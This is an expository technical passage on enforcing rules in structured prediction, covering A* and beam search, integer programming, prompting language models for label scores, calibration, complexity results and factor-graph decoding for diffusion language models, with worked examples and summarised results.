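Suppose a complete output *z* reaches the front of the queue. Nothing remains to be decided, so *h* is 0 and *g* is the actual score of *z*. Every other output is either in the queue or begins with a partial output that is in the queue. Its score cannot exceed that entry's *g* + *h*, which cannot exceed the score of *z* because *z* is at the front. So no other output scores higher than *z*.

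In the example with two entities, multiplying probabilities takes the place of adding scores:

| Step | Extended | New entries in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty) | location 0.264; person 0.216 |
| 2 | location | location, person 0.264; location, location 0.066 |
| 3 | location, person | location, person, none 0.132 |
| 4 | person | person, person 0.216; person, location 0.054 |
| 5 | person, person | person, person, kill 0.216; person, person, none 0.108 |

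Person, person, kill is now at the front and complete, so the search returns it. It never extends the two partial outputs in which entity 2 is a location. The rules do not affect the early leader until step 3, when they remove "kill" and "live-in". A rule such as "the sentence contains a verb" can fail only at the last decision, so the search may extend many partial outputs that turn out to break it.

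The same idea works with a scorer that looks at the whole output, as long as that scorer can only lower the score. *Global Neural CCG Parsing with Optimality Guarantees* (2016) applies it to grammatical parsing. A simple model supplies the bound, and a neural network that examines the whole parse adds a score of zero or less. If the search finishes, the answer is provably optimal. *A\*-Decoding* (2025) applies A\* to language models but allows estimates that are not admissible, which makes the search faster but loses this guarantee.

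The queue in A* can grow very large. Beam search limits memory by keeping only a fixed number of partial outputs at each step. In the example, a beam of one misses the best answer. The search keeps "location" for entity 1, because it scores 0.55 and "person" scores 0.45, and then chooses "person" for the next entity. The only relation the rules then permit is "none", so the search returns the assignment that scores 0.132. A beam of two also keeps "person" for entity 1 and finds the best answer.

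Beam search can also fail to find any permitted output when one exists. If another rule required the sentence to report a killing, a search with a beam of one would reach "location, person" and have no permitted choice left. Chang, Rizzolo and Roth suggest dropping some of the rules and searching again. Dropping rules is reasonable if they are soft, but for a hard constraint the system should widen the beam or call an exact solver.

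The practical difference between search and an ILP solver varies. On the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence, Chang, Rizzolo and Roth found that search gave comparable results and was much faster. Roth and Yih observed in 2007 that on several real problems an ILP solver may be no slower than search, and it guarantees the optimum. Chang and colleagues used beam search, an approximate method, for their 2012 experiments.

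Some rules are awkward to express in an ILP. On a receipt, for example, the cash paid should equal the total plus the change, but a program can check this only after it has labelled the text and converted the amounts to numbers. *Lazy-k* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2023) goes through complete labellings from most to least probable and returns the first that passes every check, so a rule can be any test that a program can run. In the example with two entities, it would stop at the second assignment. Because of the order, the first labelling to pass is the constrained argmax, though a limit on the number of attempts can end the search without an answer.

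Enforcing the rules raised a neural model's score from 44.5% to 82.1% on one set of receipts and from 81.2% to 94.9% on another. These gains look larger than they are. Obeying the rules directly raises the score, which is F1, a standard measure of accuracy, multiplied by the share of documents that obey all the rules. Hemmer and colleagues also excluded from the test sets any documents whose correct labels broke the rules, which were 12% to 30% of the documents, depending on the dataset.

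### Names and relations in news text

Roth and Yih tested the method on 1,437 sentences from news articles, each containing at least one relation of interest. The sentences contained 5,336 entities and 19,048 ordered pairs of entities, of which 17,007 had no relation. The program was given the start and end of each name and had to predict only the types and relations. They trained the entity and relation classifiers separately, then compared the classifiers' independent predictions with the ILP solution.

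Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, recall is the share of the correct answers that it finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Relation | F1 without rules | F1 with rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| located in | 48.2 | 56.2 | 43.0 → 59.5 | 54.7 → 53.2 |
| work for | 46.4 | 52.0 | 51.6 → 72.9 | 42.1 → 40.4 |
| organisation based in | 50.6 | 51.7 | 84.9 → 90.1 | 36.1 → 36.3 |
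| live in | 48.3 | 51.6 | 61.6 → 68.1 | 39.7 → 41.5 |
| kill | 77.6 | 81.7 | 73.6 → 82.2 | 82.1 → 81.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in precision. The rules removed relations that did not fit the entities but did little to recover missing ones, because "none" is allowed for every pair. The 2007 version, whose figures differ slightly, adds significance tests. The gain for "located in" was significant at the 99% level, but the gain for "kill" was not significant at the 95% level. When the relation classifier already had the predicted entity types as an input, the rules helped much less, and F1 for "live in" fell from 53.5 to 53.0.

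Roth and Yih also counted incoherent predictions, in which the program got a relation right but one of its entities wrong. Adding the rules reduced the share of incoherent predictions from between 5% and 25% to zero. The rules guarantee this result because each relation fixes the types of both entities, so a correct relation forces correct types.

In an example from the 2007 version, the rules helped correct two errors but left a third. The classifiers labelled Milan Ernjakovic, a politician, as a location and the Serb Democratic Party as a person, both by narrow margins. The relation classifier was fairly confident that Ernjakovic worked for the party, and the solver used this to correct both types. But the solver also kept a false claim that he worked for another party, the Serb Radical Party, because that claim linked a person to an organisation and so broke no rule.

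In a further test, Roth and Yih added a rule that they had not used in training either classifier. They imagined a user asking "who killed whom?" about a sentence known to report a killing, so the rule required at least one pair of entities to have the relation "kill". F1 for "kill" rose to 86.2, partly because the rule added information about which sentences report a killing. For comparison, Roth and Yih trained a relation classifier with the correct entity types as an input. It reached only 78.2 on "kill", although it beat the constrained system on the other four relations.

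### Soft and hard rules on references and advertisements

Chang and colleagues tested CCMs on two tasks: splitting references into 13 fields, and splitting advertisements for rented flats into 12. They wrote about a dozen rules for each. For example, a reference must begin with an author or editor, each field may appear only once, and "pp." belongs in the page-number field. The scorer was a hidden Markov model, a simple sequence model. The rules were soft, with penalties estimated from the training data. The figures are percentages of words labelled correctly, averaged over five random training sets.

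| Task | Labelled examples | Without rules | With soft rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 5 | 58.5 | 71.6 |
| References | 20 | 70.8 | 81.2 |
| References | 300 | 86.7 | 93.9 |
| Advertisements | 5 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Advertisements | 100 | 76.3 | 80.8 |

The gain in percentage points from the rules shrinks as the training set grows, but on references the rules remove a larger share of the errors with 300 training examples (54%) than with 5 (32%). The additional examples taught the model a lot, but they didn't teach it the constraints in the rules.

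Some rules helped much more than others. With five labelled references, the punctuation rule alone raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.7%, and the rule that four-digit numbers starting with 19 or 20 are dates, also used alone, raised it from 58.5% to 61.5%. Most of the others added less than half a point. A few slightly lowered accuracy when Chang and colleagues also used them to label extra training data. The rule about how a reference begins lowered it from 64.55% to 64.52%, and a rule about the words "tech" and "technical" lowered it to 64.43%. Differences this small could easily be chance. For the model trained on labelled data alone, their table shows a small gain from the rule allowing each field only once, from 58.48% to 58.69%, although Chang and colleagues write that this rule hurt the model.

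They compared soft and hard versions of the rules in the setting with extra training data, where the program used the rules to help label 1,000 more examples and then learned from those examples.

| Task | Labelled examples | Soft rules | Hard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 5 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| References | 300 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| Advertisements | 5 | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| Advertisements | 100 | 82.0 | 79.6 |

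The soft rules did better with the most labelled data because some correct answers break the rules. For instance, one rule for advertisements requires every field to be at least three words long, which a field containing only a price would break. With only five references, the hard rules did slightly better, perhaps because five examples are too few to estimate good penalties.

This comparison mixes two effects, since the rules influenced both training and use. Chang and colleagues also tested hard rules only at inference time, with a different scorer, a structured perceptron trained without any rules. Adding the rules raised accuracy from 42.5% to 53.8% with five labelled advertisements, but lowered it from 76.1% to 75.3% with 100. A better scorer makes fewer mistakes that the rules can correct, but the number of correct answers that the rules forbid stays the same, so a hard rule with exceptions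 eventually introduces more errors than it corrects.

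## Taking scores from a language model, and when training still helps

A solver needs a score for every option it considers. Roth and Yih got these scores by training classifiers on labelled news sentences. A general language model can supply scores without task-specific training, but it assigns probabilities to tokens, so the designer has to write prompts that turn those probabilities into scores for labels.

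Mehta, Pyatkin and Srikumar (2024), in *Promptly Predicting Structures*, did this for two tasks. One was coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a document refer to the same thing. For each pair of expressions, they asked a model whether the first refers to the second. The score for linking the pair was the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". An ILP solver then found the highest-scoring set of links that obeys transitivity, which requires that if A and B refer to the same thing, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well.

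The other task was working out who did what to whom. For "Elrond gave Aragorn the sword", the model answers separate questions about the giver, the receiver and the thing given, and no two answers may share a word. Across both tasks, the smaller models broke the rules in at least 34% of the cases checked, and searching for a permitted output reduced this to zero. GPT-4 received all the questions about a verb at once, with the rules in its prompt. It got many more answers right than the smaller models, but 6% to 7% of its answers still clashed.

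### Five ways to get a score

Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, compared five ways of scoring a label.

| Method | What the model receives | Score for a label | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | a statement that the label applies | probability of "true", divided by the total over all labels | yes |
| Multiple choice | the labels as lettered options | probability of the label's letter | yes |
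| Text given label | a description of the label, then the text | how probable the text is after that description, compared with the other labels | yes, for the input text |
| Repeated sampling | the same question ten times | share of the answers that name the label | no |
| Stated confidence | a label and a request for a number from 0 to 100 | average of ten replies | no |

If the probability of "true" is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three labels, dividing each by their total, 1.8, gives scores of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Repeated sampling and stated confidence need only the text of the replies, so they work with closed models whose providers hide token probabilities. Scoring the text given the label is the hardest method to use through a provider because it needs probabilities for words in the prompt as well as in the reply.

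Sampling produces coarse scores. With ten samples, a label whose true probability is 5% never appears 60% of the time, and it then gets a score of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a designer who adds logarithms, as in the example with two entities and one relation, would rule out the label as if a hard constraint forbade it.

Pauk and Pacheco avoid this by adding the probabilities instead of their logarithms. Maximizing this sum gives the output with the highest expected number of correct decisions, according to the model's scores, while maximizing the sum of logarithms gives the most probable complete output. These can be different outputs. For example, a pair of labels with probabilities 0.99 and 0.02 has a slightly larger sum than a pair with 0.5 and 0.5, but its product is only 0.02, compared with 0.25.

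### What the rules added

Pauk and Pacheco's first task used tweets by members of the US Congress. The program had to decide which of five moral foundations (such as care/harm or loyalty/betrayal) a tweet expresses, and which of 16 moral roles each person or thing in it plays. The two hard constraints were that every role had to belong to the tweet's foundation, and that no two people or things in a tweet could have the same role.

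One tweet describes a congressman meeting veterans to discuss a health care program that helps "rural vets". The language model, given a separate prompt for each label, chose authority/subversion as the tweet's moral foundation, providing care as the program's role and being loyal as the veterans' role. These labels belong to three different foundations. The solver correctly changed the tweet's foundation to care/harm and the veterans' role to target of care.

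The scores below come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with at most five worked examples in the prompt. F1 is calculated over all the decisions together. The arrows show the change when Pauk and Pacheco added the rules, and the times are for one tweet with three entities.

| Method | F1, foundations | F1, roles | Violations without rules | Prompting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | 0.498 → 0.517 | 0.444 → 0.452 | 1,297 | 12 s |
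| Multiple choice | 0.457 → 0.530 | 0.348 → 0.386 | 1,367 | 2 s |
| Repeated sampling | 0.389 → 0.456 | 0.387 → 0.388 | 1,369 | 12 s |
| Text given label | 0.410 → 0.498 | 0.274 → 0.295 | 1,410 | 274 s |
| Stated confidence | 0.416 → 0.435 | 0.261 → 0.322 | 1,587 | 179 s |

Enforcing the rules reduced violations to zero for every method, and the solver added only 0.11 seconds. Multiple choice needs only one prompt per decision, however many labels there are, while true/false needs one prompt per label, or 16 for each entity's role.

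The results on coreference were less uniform. Pauk and Pacheco tested all five methods on two collections, OntoNotes and a set of biomedical abstracts called GENIA. Enforcing the transitivity rule raised F1 in seven of the ten cases and lowered it in three. With multiple choice on GENIA, F1 rose from 0.721 to 0.759. When the score was the probability of the text given the label, F1 fell from 0.357 to 0.305. So their claim that inference improves accuracy with every prompting method does not hold for their weakest scorers. They suspect that those scores were too poor for the rule to help.

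### Why calibration matters more once there are rules

A scorer is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the links it scores at 80% should be correct. If each decision is made separately, poor calibration often does no harm, since only the order of the labels matters. But a solver compares scores across decisions, so the sizes of the probabilities matter too.

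In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, a model correctly linked "T-Mobile" to "carrier" but also linked it to "BlackBerry Curve 8900", a phone. Here is a simplified version with invented scores. The last column adds 1 to each score, as a model biased towards "yes" might.

| Link | Score | Score with bias |
|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile and carrier | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| T-Mobile and BlackBerry | 1.0 | 2.0 |
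| carrier and BlackBerry | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A positive score means "yes", so the separate answers are yes, yes and no in both columns, which breaks transitivity. With the original scores, the best permitted output keeps only the link between T-Mobile and the carrier, for a total of 2, compared with 1.5 for linking all three. With the bias, keeping only that correct link scores 3 and linking all three scores 4.5, so the solver merges the phone company with the phone. The bias changed none of the model's separate answers, so a test of those answers would have missed it.

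Some kinds of miscalibration are harmless under hard constraints. Doubling every score in the table makes the model look much more confident but doesn't change the solver's choice. Doubling only some of the scores can change it, and so can doubling all of them when there are soft constraints, because the penalties don't double too. In the tweet task, the scores for foundations and roles come from different prompts. If one prompt makes the model more overconfident than the other, the solver will give that prompt's answers too much weight.

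Pauk and Pacheco kept the language model frozen and corrected its scores with logistic regression, a simple model trained on labelled examples. In local calibration, they fitted one regression for each kind of prompt, without using the rules. In global calibration, they ran the solver during training and adjusted all the regressions together whenever the solver's answer scored higher than the correct one. Both methods used multiple-choice scores.

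| Frozen model | Foundations | Roles | GENIA coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.459 | 0.345 | 0.721 |
| Raw scores, with rules | 0.529 | 0.388 | 0.759 |
| Local calibration | 0.522 | 0.478 | 0.771 |
| Local calibration, with rules | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.800 |
| Global calibration, with rules | 0.660 | 0.594 | 0.805 |

On the tweets, the rules added 0.070 to the F1 for foundations with raw scores and nearly twice as much, 0.127, with locally calibrated ones. On coreference, the benefit shrank slightly with calibration, from 0.038 to 0.029. Local calibration also helped without any rules, which rescaling alone would not explain. The regression can also correct a preference for particular labels, and Pauk and Pacheco found that some of the prompting methods favoured authority/subversion.

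Pauk and Pacheco also prompted GPT-5 to give a tweet's foundation and all its roles in a single reply, with the rules written into the prompt. It scored 0.616 on foundations and 0.625 on roles. The small frozen model with global calibration scored higher on foundations (0.660) but lower on roles (0.594), although they write that global calibration outperforms these single-reply prompts. The comparison is uneven both ways, since GPT-5 is a much stronger model but was given only a few examples, while the regressions were trained on a labelled set.

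GPT-5 scored lower when the task was split into parts. Pauk and Pacheco sampled its answers to separate questions and applied the solver, which removed 817 rule violations but raised F1 by less than 0.02. The result was still below that of the single reply, most clearly on roles, where macro F1, which weights every label equally, was 0.473 against 0.535. A designer with a strong model should therefore try asking for the whole output first. The reply still needs to be checked, because writing the rules in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow them.

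### Consistent and still wrong

When a model's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with forecasts of future events in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They had GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast the answers to 1,587 questions, along with an average of about six logically related questions for each. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and so must those of a full set of alternatives. An event also cannot be more probable than one it implies.

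Suppose the model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5 points. The second event implies the first, so these forecasts contradict each other. Projection replaces them with the nearest consistent pair, 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast worse, because it was already correct.

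Even in the second case, the total squared error falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Projection cannot increase the total squared error over a group of related questions, because the set of consistent forecasts is convex: an average of two consistent sets of forecasts is also consistent. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point inside it, and the real outcomes, written as ones and zeros, always lie inside. Projection can still increase the error on any single question, and the accuracy figures below count only the original question in each group.

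They use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a negative change is an improvement. The last column covers the rules requiring probabilities to add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Violations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | 100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | 42% |
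| Fine-tuned model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | 86% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% | 82% |
| The same, with the reasoning but no training penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | 52% |

Projection made the forecasts perfectly consistent but barely more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the forecasts and the rules, it also made the forecasts consistent, but less accurate. Accuracy improved most when they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the reasoning behind all the forecasts in a group. Without the reasoning, this model did about as well as projection. Dropping the penalty for inconsistency did not significantly change its accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from the evidence in the reasoning. The fine-tuned model's forecasts still contained some contradictions, which a final projection could remove.

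An uninformative output can also be consistent. In Mehta and colleagues' coreference task, answering "no" to every question satisfies transitivity. On GENIA, this scored 47.4% F1, slightly above the 46.8% that one of their models scored with the solver. But on a measure that compares whole groups of expressions, always answering "no" scored 31.2% and the constrained model scored 52.6%.

If every correct output obeys the rules and the solver is exact, an output that was completely correct without the rules stays correct with them, since it already had the highest score and the rules permit it. The rules can still reduce the number of correct individual answers in a partly wrong output, because the solver may replace a correct answer to make it fit a wrong one. On one of Mehta and colleagues' sets of sentences, the rules raised the share of completely correct outputs from 36.2% to 38.8% but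 lowered the share of correct individual answers from 63.8% to 62.1%.

### Training with or without the rules

A designer with labelled examples can train the scorer without the rules and add the rules afterwards, or train through inference. Training through inference means running the solver on each training example and changing the weights only if the solver's permitted answer is wrong. Global calibration and reinforcement learning with a grammar restricting the model's output are both examples. Chang and colleagues allow either approach, since a CCM does not depend on a particular training method.

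Punyakanok, Roth and colleagues (2005), in *Learning and Inference over Constrained Output*, compared training classifiers separately with training them through inference. They concluded that training through inference is better when the separate classifiers are hard to learn, but that the difference may appear only after many examples. Training a weak classifier alone spends effort on mistakes that the rules would have corrected anyway, while training through inference concentrates on the mistakes that remain. When the classifiers are already good, few such mistakes are left to learn from. The Association for Computational Linguistics' reference page *Constrained Conditional Model* likewise describes training through inference as best in the limit, though separate training can generalise better if the components are good.

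The slides for Goldwasser, Srikumar and Roth (2012), in *Predicting Structures in NLP*, report an experiment on working out who did what to whom. Adding rules raised the score of a simple classifier, which labelled each phrase separately, from 58.15 to 74.49, and the score of a sequence model from 69.14 to 73.91. The same type of sequence model, trained through inference, scored only 69.82 and took about 180 times as long to train as the simple classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues recommend adding the rules after training unless the labels depend strongly on one another.

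Pauk and Pacheco's results with language models follow the same pattern. Fine-tuning Llama on the individual questions raised F1 for foundations to 0.710, and adding the rules raised it to 0.754. Further fine-tuning through the solver raised it to 0.764, a gain about as large as the variation between test runs. On GENIA, fine-tuning on individual questions gave 0.883, or 0.887 with the rules, and fine-tuning through the solver gave 0.890. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the task. This training also left fewer errors for the rules to correct, especially on GENIA, where they added 0.038 to the raw model's score but only 0.004 after fine-tuning.

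### A theory of when each method helps

*On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) compares constrained inference with a third option, regularisation, which adds a penalty for rule-breaking to the training objective. The paper's theory assumes that each input has exactly one correct label, that the scorer gives every label a probability, and that the rule allows at least one label for each input. The rule may be noisy, meaning it sometimes forbids the correct label.

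Let *v* be the average probability that the model gives to forbidden labels, and let *q* be the share of inputs whose correct label is forbidden. The main result is that some penalty at inference time will lower the model's log loss if and only if *v* is greater than *q*. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over inputs.

Raising the penalty slightly from zero lowers the scores of forbidden labels. This increases the loss when the correct label is forbidden, which happens with frequency *q*, and reduces it in proportion to the probability the model assigns to forbidden labels, which averages *v*. The loss therefore initially changes by *q* − *v* per unit of penalty. If *q* − *v* is not negative, larger penalties cannot help either, because the loss is a convex function of the penalty.

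For a penalty of ρ, the reduction in loss is at least

*v*(1 − e^(−ρ)) − ρ*q*

Suppose the model puts 20% of its probability on forbidden labels and the rule is wrong for 2% of inputs. A penalty of 2.3 is then guaranteed to reduce the loss by at least 0.13. At a penalty of 10, no reduction is guaranteed. A hard constraint makes the loss infinite because it gives some correct labels a probability of zero.

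If the rule is never wrong, a hard constraint is best, and it lowers the loss by exactly the negative logarithm of the model's total probability on permitted outputs, averaged over inputs. In the toy model from the first section, permitted texts have a total probability of 0.45. If `ya` is correct, enforcing the rule raises its probability from 0.35 to 0.78, which lowers the loss by −log 0.45, or about 0.80.

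This is consistent with the fall in F1 on GENIA. Log loss measures the probability of the correct label, which in a structured task would be the whole correct output, while F1 counts individual links. Wang and colleagues also prove their results for choosing a single label and leave structured outputs to later work.

Regularisation, which penalises rule violations during training, rules out models that break the rule often, so the model can learn from fewer labelled examples. It can also use unlabelled text, since checking the rule doesn't require the correct answer. However, it can bias training towards models that break the rule less but make more errors, even when every correct answer obeys the rule. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the extra error is at most λ times the gap between the violation rate of the most accurate model and the lowest violation rate that any model of that type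 can reach.

Training through inference has the opposite effect. When the hard constraint is never wrong, this training minimises the ordinary log loss minus the gain from enforcement, so it doesn't penalise a model for putting probability on forbidden outputs. A model trained this way needs the solver every time it is used.

Wang and colleagues show that a training penalty and constrained inference can work together if the penalty is small. With a noisy rule, a large penalty can leave nothing for constrained inference to improve. If the rule is wrong for 5% of inputs and the best achievable violation rate is 1%, constrained inference cannot improve the model once the penalty weight λ reaches 25.

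## When the exact solution can be computed

The methods described so far rely on a solver that finishes in reasonable time. The solver did so on Roth and Yih's news sentences, partly because each rule links one relation to only two entities. The problem gets harder when rules connect many decisions, or when the score of each decision depends on the others. A language model is an extreme case, since the probability of each token depends on every token before it.

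### NP-hard and #P-hard

The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. An example is the formula "(*v*₁ or *v*₂) and (not *v*₁ or *v*₃) and (not *v*₂ or not *v*₃)". Checking one assignment is quick, but *m* variables have 2ᵐ assignments. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for everything in NP. SAT is NP-hard, and so is integer linear programming with 0–1 variables, which Srikumar and Roth trace to Richard Karp's 1972 list of 21 NP-hard problems.

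#P-hard is the corresponding label for counting problems, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. If every clause has two variables, as in the formula above, a quick method finds a satisfying assignment, but counting them is still #P-hard.

Neither label means that a problem takes 2ᵐ steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each presented an algorithm that disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve SAT with three variables per clause grows exponentially with the number of variables. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), but neither is meant to be run. Anthropic's bound beats trying every assignment only when the logarithm of the number of clauses exceeds 8,000. Eurasia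 Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that these results leave open whether NP-hard problems have quick methods in the sense above.

### Fixed length is already hard

Pachet and Roy turn any formula with *m* variables into a language model that works like this:

1. The model writes *m* tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability ½. They stand for an assignment of false or true to each variable.
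2. It checks whether the assignment satisfies the formula.
3. If so, it writes an end marker with probability 1.
4. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens, with probability ½ each, and then the end marker.

Each next-token probability is quick to compute, as it is in a real language model. Only the assignments 010 and 101 satisfy the formula above, so the text `010` plus the end marker has probability 1/8. The failed assignment 000 leads to two texts, one for each filler token, each with probability 1/16.

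If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the most probable text encodes one. A program that finds the most probable text would therefore solve SAT, so the task is NP-hard even with no rule to enforce.

If a text must also have exactly *m* + 1 tokens, counting the end marker, finding the most probable permitted text is still NP-hard, because only satisfying assignments produce texts of that length. The total permitted probability is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, or 2/8 in the example. Computing this total exactly is #P-hard, because it gives the number of satisfying assignments. Pachet and Roy extend both results to texts with a fixed number of syllables, and the counting result also applies to filling a gap before a fixed ending.

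The total matters for sampling. Alpay and Senturk give the exact conditional probability of the next token as the model's own probability for it, multiplied by

*h*(text with that token) / *h*(text so far)

where *h* is the chance that the model, continuing freely, ends with a permitted text. In the toy model from the first section, *h* is 0.45 at the start and 0.10/0.60, or 0.167, after `x`. The exact probability of starting with `x` is therefore 0.60 × 0.167/0.45, or 22%, as before. Retrying after each rejection avoids computing *h*, but if a formula with 50 variables has one satisfying assignment, it takes about 10¹⁵ attempts on average.

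### What a worst-case result leaves open

These proofs concern a family of models, built so that some of them encode difficult formulas. They show that no fast method works for every model in the family unless every problem in NP has one. They don't show that the best 20-word sentence under a particular trained model is hard to find, because that model may have regularities a solver can use.

Integer programs are also hard in the worst case, but solvers can often solve them quickly. The speed can depend on how the problem is encoded. In an example from Srikumar and Roth, an early integer program for one kind of grammatical parsing needed a specialised cutting-plane method, while a later one based on network flow was easier to solve.

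Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a requested metre by one syllable, but another possible explanation is that the models count syllables badly. Meeting a fixed length in tokens is easy with an ordinary language model because every token has a nonzero probability, so the decoder can block the end marker until the required position and then force it. Finding the best text of that length, or sampling such texts with the right probabilities, is hard.

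### Rules about the beginning, and models with a short memory

If a rule fixes only how the text begins, the decoder can write that beginning and let the model continue. The continuations then have exactly the right conditional probabilities.

Other rules are tractable if the model has bounded memory and an automaton can check the rule. Suppose a model generates three letters, each depending only on the previous one. The first letter is `a` with probability 0.6 and `b` with probability 0.4. After `a`, the next letter is `a` with probability 0.7 and `b` with probability 0.3. After `b`, the next letter is `a` with probability 0.4 and `b` with probability 0.6. The rule requires the text to contain an odd number of `b`s.

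The solver needs to track only the last letter, which determines the model's probabilities for the next letter, and whether the count so far is odd or even. Each combination of the two is a product state.

| | Ends in `a`, even | Ends in `a`, odd | Ends in `b`, even | Ends in `b`, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 letter | 0.6 | none | none | 0.4 |
| After 2 letters | 0.42 (`aa`) | 0.16 (`ba`) | 0.24 (`bb`) | 0.18 (`ab`) |
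| After 3 letters, best | 0.294 (`aaa`) | 0.112 (`baa`) | 0.108 (`abb`) | 0.144 (`bbb`) |
| After 3 letters, total | 0.390 | 0.184 | 0.156 | 0.270 |

A text can reach the last column from `aa`, with probability 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.126, or from `bb`, with probability 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144. The solver keeps the larger number to find the best text, or adds the two to find the total probability.

The constrained argmax is `bbb`, at 0.144, although the model gives the highest probability to `aaa`, which is forbidden. The total permitted probability is 0.184 + 0.270 = 0.454. A sampler can work backwards through the same table. It chooses `b` as the last letter with probability 0.270/0.454, then chooses `bb` over `aa` for the first two letters with probability 0.144/0.270, so it produces `bbb` with its exact conditional probability, about 32%. Each extra letter takes at most eight multiplications, so 100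 letters take fewer than 800, whereas there are about 10³⁰ possible texts.

The method depends as much on the model having a short memory as on the rule being simple. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a model whose predictions depend on only the last two tokens has 2.5 billion memory states. If every earlier token matters, each possible beginning of a text is a separate state, and the table is as large as the list of all possible texts.

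### Automata and diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and predict all of them at once, rather than writing from left to right. They then fill in some positions and predict the rest again. Within one such step, the model gives each position its own probabilities, independent of what it puts in the others, so the solver only has to keep track of an automaton's states.

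Filtering each position separately can still produce invalid text. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is acceptable in either position, but a sampler that chooses each character independently can write "..". Their method instead runs a calculation over the automaton's states, like the one in the table, and draws a complete permitted text.

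They tested it on function calls, which a model writes to operate other software. On one set of JSON calls, enforcing the format raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% with greedy decoding, and from 22.3% to 69.0% with sampling. Processing the positions one by one more than doubled the running time. A faster version first samples the automaton's state at the middle of the text. The two halves are then independent, so a graphics processor can work on both in parallel and split each half again in the same way. This version added 4% to the running time.

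The sampling is exact for each step's prediction, but not for the whole process of repeated prediction, where Dang and Ermon call exact sampling intractable. For database queries, they also used a nondeterministic automaton, which can accept the same text by several routes. Their method counts that text once per route, which distorts the probabilities, though it still enforces the rule.

### Factor graphs and treewidth

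Some rules link decisions that are far apart, and an automaton has to store the earlier decision in its state until it reaches the later one. A factor graph represents the link directly. It has a node for each decision and a table, called a factor, for each score or rule. Each factor is connected to the decisions it involves.

Variable elimination solves such a graph by removing one decision at a time. In the example with two entities and one relation, the solver can remove each entity by recording its best permitted type for each possible relation.

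| Relation | Best entity 1 | Best entity 2 | Product, including the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | person, 0.45 | person, 0.80 | 0.216 |
| none | location, 0.55 | person, 0.80 | 0.132 |
| live-in | person, 0.45 | location, 0.20 | 0.009 |

The solver then picks "kill" and reads off the types, which gives the same answer as the integer program. Adding probabilities instead of taking the largest gives the total permitted probability, 0.525.

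The amount of computation depends on the largest table that elimination creates. To remove a decision, the solver builds a table over that decision and its neighbours, which are the remaining decisions that already share a table with it. The largest number of neighbours at any removal is the width of the elimination order, *w*. If every decision has at most *d* possible values, the largest table has up to *d*ʷ⁺¹ entries.

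Suppose one central decision has links to ten others, with four possible values each. If the solver removes the outer decisions first, each removal involves only two decisions, or a table of 16 entries. If it removes the centre first, that removal involves all eleven, or over four million entries. The smallest width that any order can achieve is the graph's treewidth. Chains and trees have a treewidth of 1, while a graph that links every pair of *n* decisions has one of *n* − 1. Finding the best order is itself NP-hard, so solvers use rules of thumb to choose one.

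### FactorDLM

Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, apply variable elimination to diffusion language models. At each step, their system, FactorDLM, uses the model's scores for every position to compute the highest-scoring permitted output or to sample one with exact probabilities. It fixes the values at the positions where the model is most confident, then repeats the process for the rest. Because the fixed values come from a complete permitted output, there is always a valid way to fill the remaining positions.

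One example is a copy rule, where a model answers *k* four-way multiple-choice questions and then repeats all the answers in the same order. An automaton has to remember the whole first block, so it needs at least 4ᵏ states. If two different blocks led to the same state, the automaton would accept the first block followed by a copy of the second. The factor graph needs only *k* tables of 16 entries, each requiring one answer to equal its copy. For ten questions, an existing grammar-based engine took 4.8 seconds to compile the rule and used 4.1 GiB of memory.

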